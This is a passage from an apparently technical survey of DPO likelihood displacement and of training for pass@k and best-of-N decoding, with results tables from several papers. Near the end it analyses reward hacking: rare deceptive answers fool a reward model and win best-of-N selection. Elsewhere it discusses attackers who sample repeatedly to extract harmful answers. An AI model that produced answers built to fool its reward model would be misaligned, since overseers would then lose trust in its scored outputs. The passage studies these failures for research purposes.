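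Ren and Sutherland keep the same pairs but train the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely enough to weaken the squeeze. The table shows how often two judges preferred the resulting model to one first trained only on the chosen answers.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
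| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the new model is slightly worse, as one would expect after training on rejected answers. After DPO, both judges rate it better, though by different amounts.

Displacement can still occur when the rejected answers are likely. In the refusal experiment, the model being trained generated both answers in each pair, so the rejected ones were not unusual for it, yet refusals still dropped sharply. The squeezing effect is worst when rejected answers are improbable, while the CHES score measures how similar the two answers are. A dataset can have improbable rejected answers without having overly similar pairs, and vice versa.

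### Changing the loss

A simple remedy is to add the usual likelihood loss on chosen answers to the DPO loss. This prevented the drop in the refusal experiment, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The added loss did badly on general chat data in tests by Im and colleagues. They also tested their own method, N-DPO, and DPO-Positive, which penalises the model when a chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

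| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

The drop to 4.1% on Llama is so large that the added term's weight may have been badly chosen. The term can also do harm because it trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, which in this dataset came from other models. Imitation helps only if those answers are better than what the model already writes.

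N-DPO tries to keep the combined probability of the two answers constant, so that whatever the rejected answer loses goes to the chosen one. With P⁺ and P⁻ as the typical token probabilities of the two answers, it averages log-likelihoods over length and adds the penalty

λ × [log((P⁺ + P⁻) / (P⁺_ref + P⁻_ref))]².

Using typical token probabilities keeps the penalty stable for long texts. But these probabilities don't add up to 1 over all texts, so holding their sum constant only approximates the original idea. On Llama, N-DPO raised the average score on seven general benchmarks by 3.0 points, while DPO lowered it by 3.3.

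**Replacing the KL penalty.** Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to DPO's KL penalty. The KL divergence averages f(t) = t log t over all texts, weighted by their old probabilities, where t is a text's new probability divided by its old one. The DPO loss contains only the stored answers, and they prove that it would be the same if the penalty covered only those answers. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some unseen text has at least as high a reward as every stored answer, the best solution with this narrower penalty gives each stored answer at most 37% of its old probability.

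A function whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above removes this pressure. The researchers chose (log t)²/2, which leads to a loss called SquaredPO:

SquaredPO loss = −log σ(β × (log t⁺)/t⁺ − β × (log t⁻)/t⁻).

Suppose the chosen answer's probability stays the same and the rejected one's log-likelihood falls by 3. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is still 0.554, but the SquaredPO loss is only 0.002, so SquaredPO training almost stops changing this pair. The SquaredPO loss also increases if the chosen answer's probability rises beyond about 2.7 times its old value, because (log t)/t, where t is the ratio of new to old probability, is highest at t = e.

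Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates against the untrained model.

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch of DPO, 99.6% kept falling in every later epoch, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The new loss clearly prevents the damage from long training, but it hardly improved the summaries, and stopping DPO after one epoch worked about as well. The theory is also incomplete. A fall to 37% of the original probability is a drop of only 1 in log-likelihood, and Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

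**Weakening the push on rejected answers.** Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, designed a loss for models that answer questions about images. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be β times the change in each answer's log-likelihood since training began. ACPO replaces r⁺ − r⁻ in the DPO loss with r⁺ − α × r⁻, and sets

α = (r⁺ − target) / r⁻, limited to between 0 and 1,

where the target is 0.1 for each token in the two answers. For two ten-token answers, the target is 2. If r⁺ is 1 and r⁻ is −2, the margin of 3 exceeds the target, α is 0.5, and the push on the rejected answer is half as strong relative to the pull on the chosen one.

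On the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 model, DPO lowered the score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's worse result to likelihood displacement. But r⁺ ended near +10 under ACPO and at about +2 under DPO, so DPO left the chosen answers less probable than at their peak but still more probable than before training. By Razin and colleagues' definition, that isn't displacement. The comparison therefore shows that protecting chosen answers helped, but not that displacement caused the errors. The training data are also private.

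Weakening the push on rejected answers may reduce DPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push contributes to it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* instead changes the optimiser, because its analysis links the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply.

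### When a fall does no harm

In tests by Im and colleagues, DPO raised the win rates of all three models, even though it is known to make chosen answers less likely. They attribute much of that drop in likelihood to a few tokens, such as those whose log-probability fell by about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The effect of such a drop depends on how probable the token was. If its probability falls from 1% to 0.00005%, the whole answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable, but greedy decoding never chose that token and plain sampling chose it only once in 100 draws. If its probability falls from 90% to 0.004%, almost every output changes at that point. Im and colleagues argue that improbable tokens dominate the updates, which would make the harmless case more common. Their measurements show that the drops are concentrated, but not how often they affect tokens the decoder would have picked.

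*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides a direct comparison. The researchers trained two speech models to prefer expert recordings or synthetic speech to their own output. They tracked the likelihood of the expert speech and the word error rate, which is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong. Both models started with a word error rate of 4.27% on the test below. APO-zero is a preference loss that scores the chosen and rejected outputs separately. Staged DPO first trains on the beginnings of expert speech, which the model completes itself.

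| Model and expert speech | Loss | Change in log-likelihood per token | Word error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, real recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 6.33% |
| CosyVoice, synthetic speech | DPO | −0.318 | 2.60% |
| CosyVoice, real recordings | APO-zero | +0.083 | 3.70% |
| GPT-SoVITS, real recordings | Staged DPO | +0.102 | 4.87% |

The chosen answer's likelihood fell by nearly the same amount in two cases, but the result was much worse in one and much better in the other. In another case, the likelihood rose and the result was slightly worse. The quality of the expert speech is a likely reason the two CosyVoice runs with DPO differed. Real recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when they were converted into CosyVoice's own tokens, but the synthetic speech kept its advantage. These are single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the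 large ones are enough to show that the chosen answer's likelihood is not a reliable measure of output quality.

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is most likely to be harmless when the probability can move to many other good answers. Razin and colleagues suspect this is common in ordinary chat, where DPO has often worked well. A harmful request has far fewer good alternatives, because an answer that doesn't refuse usually complies at least in part. The danger is greatest when both answers in a pair already show the desired behaviour, since their difference then does nothing to preserve it. Long training adds to the risk, as seen in DPO's summaries after four epochs.

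The loss and the margin improve in all of these cases, so developers can't use them to tell the cases apart. The chosen answer's log-likelihood shows whether that answer has become less likely, but not which texts have become more likely. Developers can see those texts directly by sampling answers at intervals during training, with the decoder that users will get. In the refusal experiment, counting refusals among such samples would have exposed the problem while the loss was still improving.

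## Training for decoders that draw many samples

Some decoders draw many answers and return only one of them. If a program can check the answers, as it can for code or mathematics, the number that matters is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The best model for one sample can be the wrong one for several. Suppose two models face two problems:

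| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

P is better if the user gets one answer, but Q is far better if they get four. Extra samples hardly help P because it nearly always solves the first problem and never solves the second.

### Where pass@k training puts its effort

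A developer who expects to draw k samples can train for pass@k directly. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with respect to p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹,

so training multiplies each problem's usual update by this weight. Ordinary reward training is the case k = 1, where every problem has a weight of 1. With k = 8, the weights are:

| Success rate p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.26 | 1.0 |
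| 0.05 | 5.6 |

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 90 times the weight of one that it solves half the time.

A large weight doesn't help if the model never succeeds, because there are no correct samples to learn from. At p = 0.001, a batch of eight samples contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it could almost never solve. Training for pass@k made no more of them solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of k did worse. Their method gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution, so it produces some correct answers to learn from.

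### Why pass@1 can fall

On a single problem, training for pass@k can't conflict with training for pass@1, because one update is a multiple of the other. Even so, several groups have found that pass@k training lowered pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to all problems sharing the same model weights, so that an update that helps with one problem can hurt another.

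They give each problem an agreement score, which is positive if learning that problem would also raise average pass@1 and negative if it would lower it. A small step of pass@k training lowers pass@1 when the average of weight times agreement is negative. Suppose the model solves 90% of problems half the time, and these have an agreement of 1. It solves the other 10% only 5% of the time, and these have an agreement of −2. The averages are

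- k = 1: 0.9 × 1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.7
- k = 8: 0.9 × 0.06 × 1 − 0.1 × 5.6 × 2 ≈ −1.1

The sign changes between k = 3 and k = 4. Barakat and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever the interfering problems are all harder than the rest, a condition they note may not always hold. If learning the hard problems also helps with the others, pass@k training raises both measures.

A test for the effect in a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, used 86 hard and 464 easy competition problems. The average agreement was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. Leaving out all problems of medium difficulty makes this contrast sharper than it would be in an ordinary training set.

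A full training run is better evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 and tested it on 500 other problems. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last column compares the directions of the pass@1 and pass@8 updates. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Similarity of the two updates |
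|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points while pass@8 rose by 1.7, and the two updates pointed in increasingly opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The table compares the model with its starting point, not with a model trained for pass@1, so it doesn't show how much pass@1 accuracy a developer gives up by training for pass@8 instead.

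### Using k to control sharpening

In November 2026, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, solved the KL-penalised objective exactly for pass@k. The solution has the same form as in ordinary reward training, except that β, the price of drifting from the reference model, becomes

β / (k(1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹), where p\* is the success rate after training.

The price is very high for easy problems, so the model stays close to the reference model there. With β = 1, exact training on two separate problems would give:

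| | Before training | Trained for k = 1 | Trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easier problem | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| Success rate, harder problem | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Average pass@1 | 28% | 43% | 36% |
| Average pass@8 | 67% | 83% | 92% |

In this example, training for k = 8 raises pass@1 by only about half as much as training for k = 1, even though the two problems don't interfere with each other. Pass@k training can therefore produce a smaller gain in pass@1 even without interference, but it can lower pass@1 below its starting value only if problems interfere.

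The new quantity depends only on k, β and the reference model's success rate on the problem. A developer can estimate that rate once from stored samples and then train with one new sample per problem instead of k. Matrenok and colleagues call this method KAPPO. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, it performed about as well as a method that draws k new samples per problem, and estimating the success rates added at most 5% to the training time.

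For OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B models trained on MATH and tested on the 2026 AIME, the benefit of k = 1 training shrank as the number of test samples grew. Training with a larger k usually gave a smaller gain in pass@1 but did better with many samples.

### Rewards that anticipate best-of-N

Many tasks have no checker that says right or wrong, so a reward model has to choose the best of N answers. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, adapt the training reward to this choice. Their target is the win rate after selection, which is how often the trained model's best-of-N answer beats the reference model's best-of-N answer. The method has three steps:

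1. **Convert rewards to ranks.** The reference model writes 100 answers to each training prompt. A new answer's rank u is the share of these that it beats, with ties counting as half.
2. **Transform the ranks.** A formula chosen for the decoding procedure turns each rank into a new reward. For best-of-4, the researchers use e¹⁰ᵘ.
3. **Train as usual.** Reinforcement learning maximises the new reward with the ordinary KL penalty.

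The spread of raw rewards varies from prompt to prompt, whereas ranks put all prompts on the same scale. They also keep the order of the answers, which is the only information that best-of-N uses.

The table shows the effect of the second step. Worst-of-4 represents an attacker who asks for the same harmful content four times and keeps the worst answer. The best-of-4 column is divided by e¹⁰ so its highest value is 1.

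| Rank u | Reward for best-of-4 | Reward for worst-of-4, −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.00005 |

An average answer adds almost nothing to the best-of-4 score, because one of the other three samples is usually better. With worst-of-4, only bad answers affect the score, so training concentrates on making them less likely.

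Balashankar and colleagues prove that a suitable transformed reward exists for any decoding procedure. Finding that reward is usually impractical because it depends on the trained model. But best-of-N and worst-of-N depend only on how the reward ranks outputs, so they could compare formulas for transforming the reward by calculation, without training a language model for each one.

Compared with the best rival method, this method raised the best-of-4 win rate of Google's PaLM-2 S by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and up to 8% on summaries of Reddit posts, and raised its worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5% on harmful requests. The judge was a larger reward model that agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time, so people might see a smaller improvement.

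### Compute Aligned Training

Chow and colleagues also developed fine-tuning for best-of-N, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, say that this earlier method approximates the selection step. Their own paper, from April 2026, derives training weights for several procedures from one principle. Where ordinary fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the correct answer, theirs raises the logarithm of the chance that the whole procedure succeeds. For pass@N, this multiplies the ordinary update by

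N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

With N = 64, the weight is 0.97 at p = 0.001, 0.13 at p = 0.05 and almost zero at p = 0.5. Because the weight never exceeds 1, fine-tuning for pass@N can only shrink updates, and it shrinks them most for answers that the model already finds. Reinforcement learning for pass@k also amplifies the updates on hard problems.

Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, needs different weights. If the correct answer needs five votes out of nine, the weight in reinforcement learning is 2.5 at p = 0.5, 0.04 at p = 0.9 and 0.003 at p = 0.05. Training gives the most weight to problems where the vote is likely to be close, and almost none to the hard problems that matter most for pass@k. A model trained for one of these procedures may therefore be poorly suited to the other, even with the same number of samples.

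Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers to MATH problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@32 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 15.8 | 29.6 | 37.9 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| pass@4 | 15.2 | 30.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 57.5 | 63.8 |
| pass@16 | 14.5 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
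| pass@64 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 38.7 | 49.4 | 59.3 | 67.6 |

Training for pass@64 raised pass@64 by 7.8 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.3. The standard errors are around 2 points, so the gain is clearer than the loss. The gains were smaller for majority voting, where a model trained for 16 votes scored 25.9% with 16 votes, compared with 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, training for pass@16 instead of pass@1 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%.

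In two experiments with a model that generates protein sequences, training for best-of-4 improved single samples in one and worsened them in the other. In the first, the reward had a low peak and a high peak with a penalised region between them. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the low peak, with an average reward of 3.18 for a single sample, while training for best-of-4 reached the high peak and averaged 9.73. In the second, more complex task, best-of-4 training raised the expected best reward among four samples from 8.02 to 9.05, but lowered the reward of a single sample from 7.26 to 5.82.

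### Splitting the samples between several models

All these methods draw every sample from the same model, which can waste samples on repeats. If a model has five equally likely ways to approach a problem, five samples cover all of them only 3.8% of the time. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano instead trained five versions of a model together and drew one sample from each (*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, November 2026). The versions share one frozen network, and each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trained weights.

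In the opening example, suppose a developer could pair P with a model that solves the second problem 90% of the time and never solves the first. One sample from each model would then give a 0.9 chance of solving whichever problem is posed, compared with 0.64 for two samples from Q.

The researchers rewarded the five adapters for solving a problem as a group. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the adapters' pass@1 is the average across all five.

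| Task | One model: pass@1 | Five adapters: pass@1 | One model: pass@5 | Five adapters: pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 93.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 99.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 56.8 | 39.8 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| Small sudokus | 40.9 | 34.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 |
| Word problems | 52.1 | 56.6 | 85.5 | 90.4 |

Pass@5 rose on all four tasks. More trainable weights don't explain the gain on the sudokus, since a single adapter five times as large still scored 74.2%. The adapters specialised. On the logic puzzles, under greedy decoding, the best two together solved 74.6% of problems, while all five together solved 93.6%.

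Because of this specialisation, the system's performance depends on how many samples are drawn and which adapter produces each one. On three of the four tasks, choosing an adapter at random for each of the five samples gave a lower pass@5 than the ordinary single model. On an arithmetic task, accuracy with only one answer also fell from 93.4% to 32.5%, or to 62.9% with the best adapter.

### When the selector is wrong

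Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. A flawed reward model can make more samples harmful. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good, 69% are bad, and 1% are worse still but fool the reward model into giving them the highest score. The reward model ranks all other answers correctly. Best-of-N then returns a good answer if the batch contains at least one good answer and no deceptive one, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ:

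| N | Batch contains a good answer | Best-of-N returns a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 53% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 8% |

Researchers call this decline over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It comes from a systematic error, not from random scoring noise as in the beam search example. The reward model here orders about 98% of random pairs of answers correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem.

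Training for best-of-N may make such errors more harmful. In this example, the deceptive answers have an average rank of 0.995 and the good ones 0.84. As plain rewards, these ranks differ by a factor of 1.2. After the best-of-4 transformation e¹⁰ᵘ, they differ by a factor of 4.7, so training favours the deceptive answers much more strongly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed over-optimisation with real reward models. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini and used four reward models to select among them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics, relative to a single sample. The last column is for a more cautious selection method they developed.

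| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, drawing thousands of samples gave worse results than drawing one. With the two strongest, plain best-of-N did as well as the cautious method. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method because the researchers tuned its main setting but kept N fixed.

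### When best-of-N is the best choice

Huang and colleagues also derived how far best-of-N can fall short of a better model that a developer would like to match. Two quantities matter. The error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the reward model's scores and the true rewards, over the reference model's answers. The coverage C measures how much more often the better model gives its typical answers than the reference model does. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

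C/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better model's. The second term rises because selection can make any answer up to N times as frequent, so the mean squared error over selected answers can be up to Nε², whose square root is ε√N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

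No selection method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, which is 0.03 in this example. Best-of-N doesn't always reach that limit, even with the best N, but the cautious method does. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, then samples an answer according to these weights. One setting controls how much the reward model's scores affect the choice, and N controls only the amount of computation, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

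Best-of-N comes close to the limit when the better model makes no answer much more than C times as frequent as it is in the reference model. Tasks where answers are either right or wrong meet this condition. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the ideal model makes every correct answer exactly ten times as frequent. The first term then shrinks exponentially, and about 50 samples bring the total down to 0.08. This may explain why the cautious method had little advantage with good reward models.

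For open-ended tasks, the answer depends on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that true rewards are rarely observable in such tasks, so they measure win rates instead. They also judge a reward model by how often it ranks two answers in the wrong order. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so multiplying every score by ten changes the reward model's squared error but not the selected answer.

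Sriraman and Block prove that, by these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and the 2025 method can be much worse. The two results are compatible because a high win rate doesn't guarantee a high average reward. In both analyses, too large an N leads to over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block propose another variant of best-of-N that avoids this, and prove that it keeps the optimal win rate however many samples it draws.

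### When the number of samples is unknown

A developer often can't know how many samples a user will draw. Barakat and colleagues point out that even systems built to make several attempts may have to rely on one, because of cost, delay or the lack of a checker. A rough estimate of how often users will draw one sample or several may be enough to choose between two candidates. For example, if some requests get one sample and the rest get four, P is better than Q only when at least 88% of requests get one.

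Training for a moderate number of samples is a reasonable default. In Ousherovitch and Tewari's results, the model trained for pass@16 was never more than 1.4 points behind the best model at any number of samples from 1 to 64. The model trained for pass@64 was up to 2.3 points behind, and the ordinarily trained model was up to 7.8 behind. InfAlign's formulas also worked at numbers of samples they weren't chosen for. In Balashankar and colleagues' tests, the versions for best-of-2 and best-of-4 both beat the rival methods at N = 2, 4 and 32.

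Another option is to train for many values of k at once. Mahajan and colleagues describe a method by Tajwar and colleagues that maximises

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@k/k.

Dividing by k cancels the factor k in each weight, so the total weight on a problem is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / p.

For k = 8, the weight is 6.7 at p = 0.05 and 2.0 at p = 0.5. The harder problem gets about three times the weight of the easier one, compared with 90 times under pass@8 alone. The weight also never falls below 1, so training continues to improve the model on problems it already solves fairly often. Interference could still lower pass@1, but the smaller difference in weights makes this less likely.

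If a reward model chooses the answer, the developer also needs an upper limit on N. The developer can't calculate this limit directly from the theory, because ε and C are unknown and vary between prompts. Instead, the developer can draw large batches of answers to prompts with trusted human ratings or known answers, have the reward model select from subsets of different sizes, and find the size at which true quality stops rising. The developer should repeat this test after further training, because the new model may produce deceptive answers more often.

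For harmful requests, the attacker chooses N, and even rare harmful answers turn up after enough attempts. InfAlign's worst-of-N training can make these answers rarer, but Balashankar and colleagues tested it against a fixed number of attempts, and an attacker can make more.
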